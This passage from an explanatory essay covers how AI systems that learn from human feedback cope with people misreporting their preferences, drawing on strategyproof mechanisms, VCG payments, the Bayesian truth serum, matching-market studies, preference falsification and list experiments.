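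Now suppose they have to eat the dinner they choose before the robot cooks the next one. Choosing pizza is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 in total, and choosing curry is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so honesty is best. Fickinger and colleagues show that, across all the ways of dividing 1 unit of utility among the three dinners, the share in which someone could gain by lying falls from 1/3 to 1/9.

The protection weakens as the robot's later choices become more important. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in an earlier paper with the same main title, show that the impossibility theorem applies again when the demonstration matters little compared with what the robot does afterwards. A person gives up little by choosing one dinner they don't want if doing so influences a year of the robot's cooking. A robot could keep the incentive to be honest stronger by letting people continue to make some of the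 choices.

*The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a regulator that offers people incentives to choose sustainable options. Someone who would take the train anyway could pretend to prefer driving to get a bigger incentive. To be convincing, they would sometimes have to drive, which they like less, and this limits how much they can gain by pretending.

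### Paying people

Payments can also discourage misleading reports. Under a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, each person pays an amount equal to the harm their report does to everyone else. In the example of detail and warmth, the first rater's false report lowers the outcome's value to the second rater by 1/2, so the first rater would have to pay 1/2 to gain 1/4. The first rater would then do better by reporting honestly, as long as the raters' values can be measured in money.

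*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also discusses paying people for honest opinions when nobody can check the answers. In one method, the Bayesian truth serum, people give their own opinion and guess what others will say. They earn more if their opinion turns out to be more common than people guessed.

Payments can also reveal goals without anyone having to report them. A security seeker facing an armed rival gains 1 from arming, so it will disarm once somebody offers it more than 1. The offer at which it switches reveals its gain. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, point out that simply trying different offers doesn't work with players who learn from experience, because past payments keep affecting what they do.

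One solution is to set up a contest between the payer and the player. The player chooses actions to get the most utility and money, while the payer keeps adjusting the payments to leave the player with as little as possible. In the long run, the payments cancel out the differences in utility between the player's actions, so the payer can work out those differences from the average payments. When there are several players, the payer sends them signals so that it can learn about one player at a time. The players don't have to be in equilibrium, but they must learn well enough to have little regret. Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds, and the total cost grows with the number of rounds.

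Neither ordinary play nor Zhang and colleagues' method can reveal how much a country wants its rival to disarm. Offering to pay the country to change its vote on a treaty could help. A security seeker values the treaty at 2 more than the stand-off, so it would turn down the treaty only if offered more than 2.

Payments can change the outcome too. Someone could offer each of two armed security seekers slightly more than 1 to disarm. Once both had disarmed, the payments could stop, because neither would gain by arming again. Two advantage seekers would need payments indefinitely to stay disarmed. Zhang and colleagues show how to use payments to steer players towards better outcomes without knowing their goals beforehand.

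*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* avoids payments because they are "often impractical". A company could pay a few hundred professional raters, but calculating a payment for every click by millions of users would be much harder. Few governments would accept money from an adviser that was experimenting with their defences.

### People who misreport anyway

Some people misreport their preferences even when honesty is their best strategy. In Israel, applicants to graduate programmes in psychology rank their choices under deferred acceptance, which is strategyproof for them. Some programmes offer the same place with or without funding. The funding is prestigious and has no conditions, so almost everyone should prefer the funded place. Yet Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer found in *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment* that many applicants ranked the unfunded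 place higher. The organisers had told them in several ways that they couldn't gain by misreporting, and that nobody would publish their rankings. The journal version, *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, draws the same conclusion from the same applications.

These applicants may have thought that asking for less would improve their chances, but an AI that trusted their rankings because the procedure rewards honesty would conclude that they preferred to pay their own fees. *The Mechanism Is Truthful, Why Aren't You?* (2017) reviews evidence from several countries and finds that misreporting is more common among people with lower cognitive ability and people who expect stronger competition. The second pattern suggests that people may still react to their rivals even when the rule gives them no reason to.

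Highly educated people who know the system make the same mistake. In *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) gave 1,714 medical students a task similar to the match that assigns new doctors to hospitals. Although the students had just taken part in the real match, 23% misreported their preferences in the task.

Some of these rankings may not be mistakes. A person who hates disappointment may prefer not to ask for a funded place they expect to lose, because asking would raise their hopes. Their ranking then reflects a real wish to avoid disappointment, but it still misrepresents which place they would rather have. An assistant could find out which one that is by asking, "If the programme offered you both places today, which would you take?" This question removes the competition, so the person only has to compare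 the two places.

### Answers that other people can see

Strategyproof rules deal only with people who want to influence the result, but people may also care what others think of their answer. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. A minister who privately supports a treaty might call for more weapons in front of colleagues for fear of looking weak. Replacing the mean with the median wouldn't help, because the minister benefits from the public statement whatever the result.

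Preference falsification can hide what a whole group wants. Suppose ten ministers all privately want a treaty. The first will say so publicly once one colleague has, the second once two have, and so on up to the ninth, who is waiting for nine. The tenth, like the first, is waiting for one. Nobody speaks, so an AI that learned from their public statements would conclude that the treaty had no support. If the tenth minister decides to speak anyway, the others follow one after another. The AI would see a complete reversal of opinion, although only the tenth minister's willingness to speak first had changed.

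A secret ballot removes much of this pressure. It let hockey players who skated without helmets support a rule requiring everyone to wear one. But people have to believe the ballot is secret, which may be difficult when an AI keeps a record of every conversation.

Researchers can give people more protection with a list experiment. They show one group three harmless statements and ask each person how many they agree with, but not which ones. They show a second group the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "The government should offer to disarm." If the first group agrees with 1.2 statements on average and the second with 1.55, about 35% of people agree with the sensitive statement. Unless someone agrees with all the statements or none, nobody can tell from their number what they think about disarming.

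Because of this protection, an AI also can't use the method to learn what any particular person wants. The method also needs large groups, because the estimate is a small difference between two averages. It could help a government find out whether its citizens would support a treaty, but an AI adviser with only one representative to ask would need to talk to that person in private, and the representative would need to trust the adviser not to repeat the answer.
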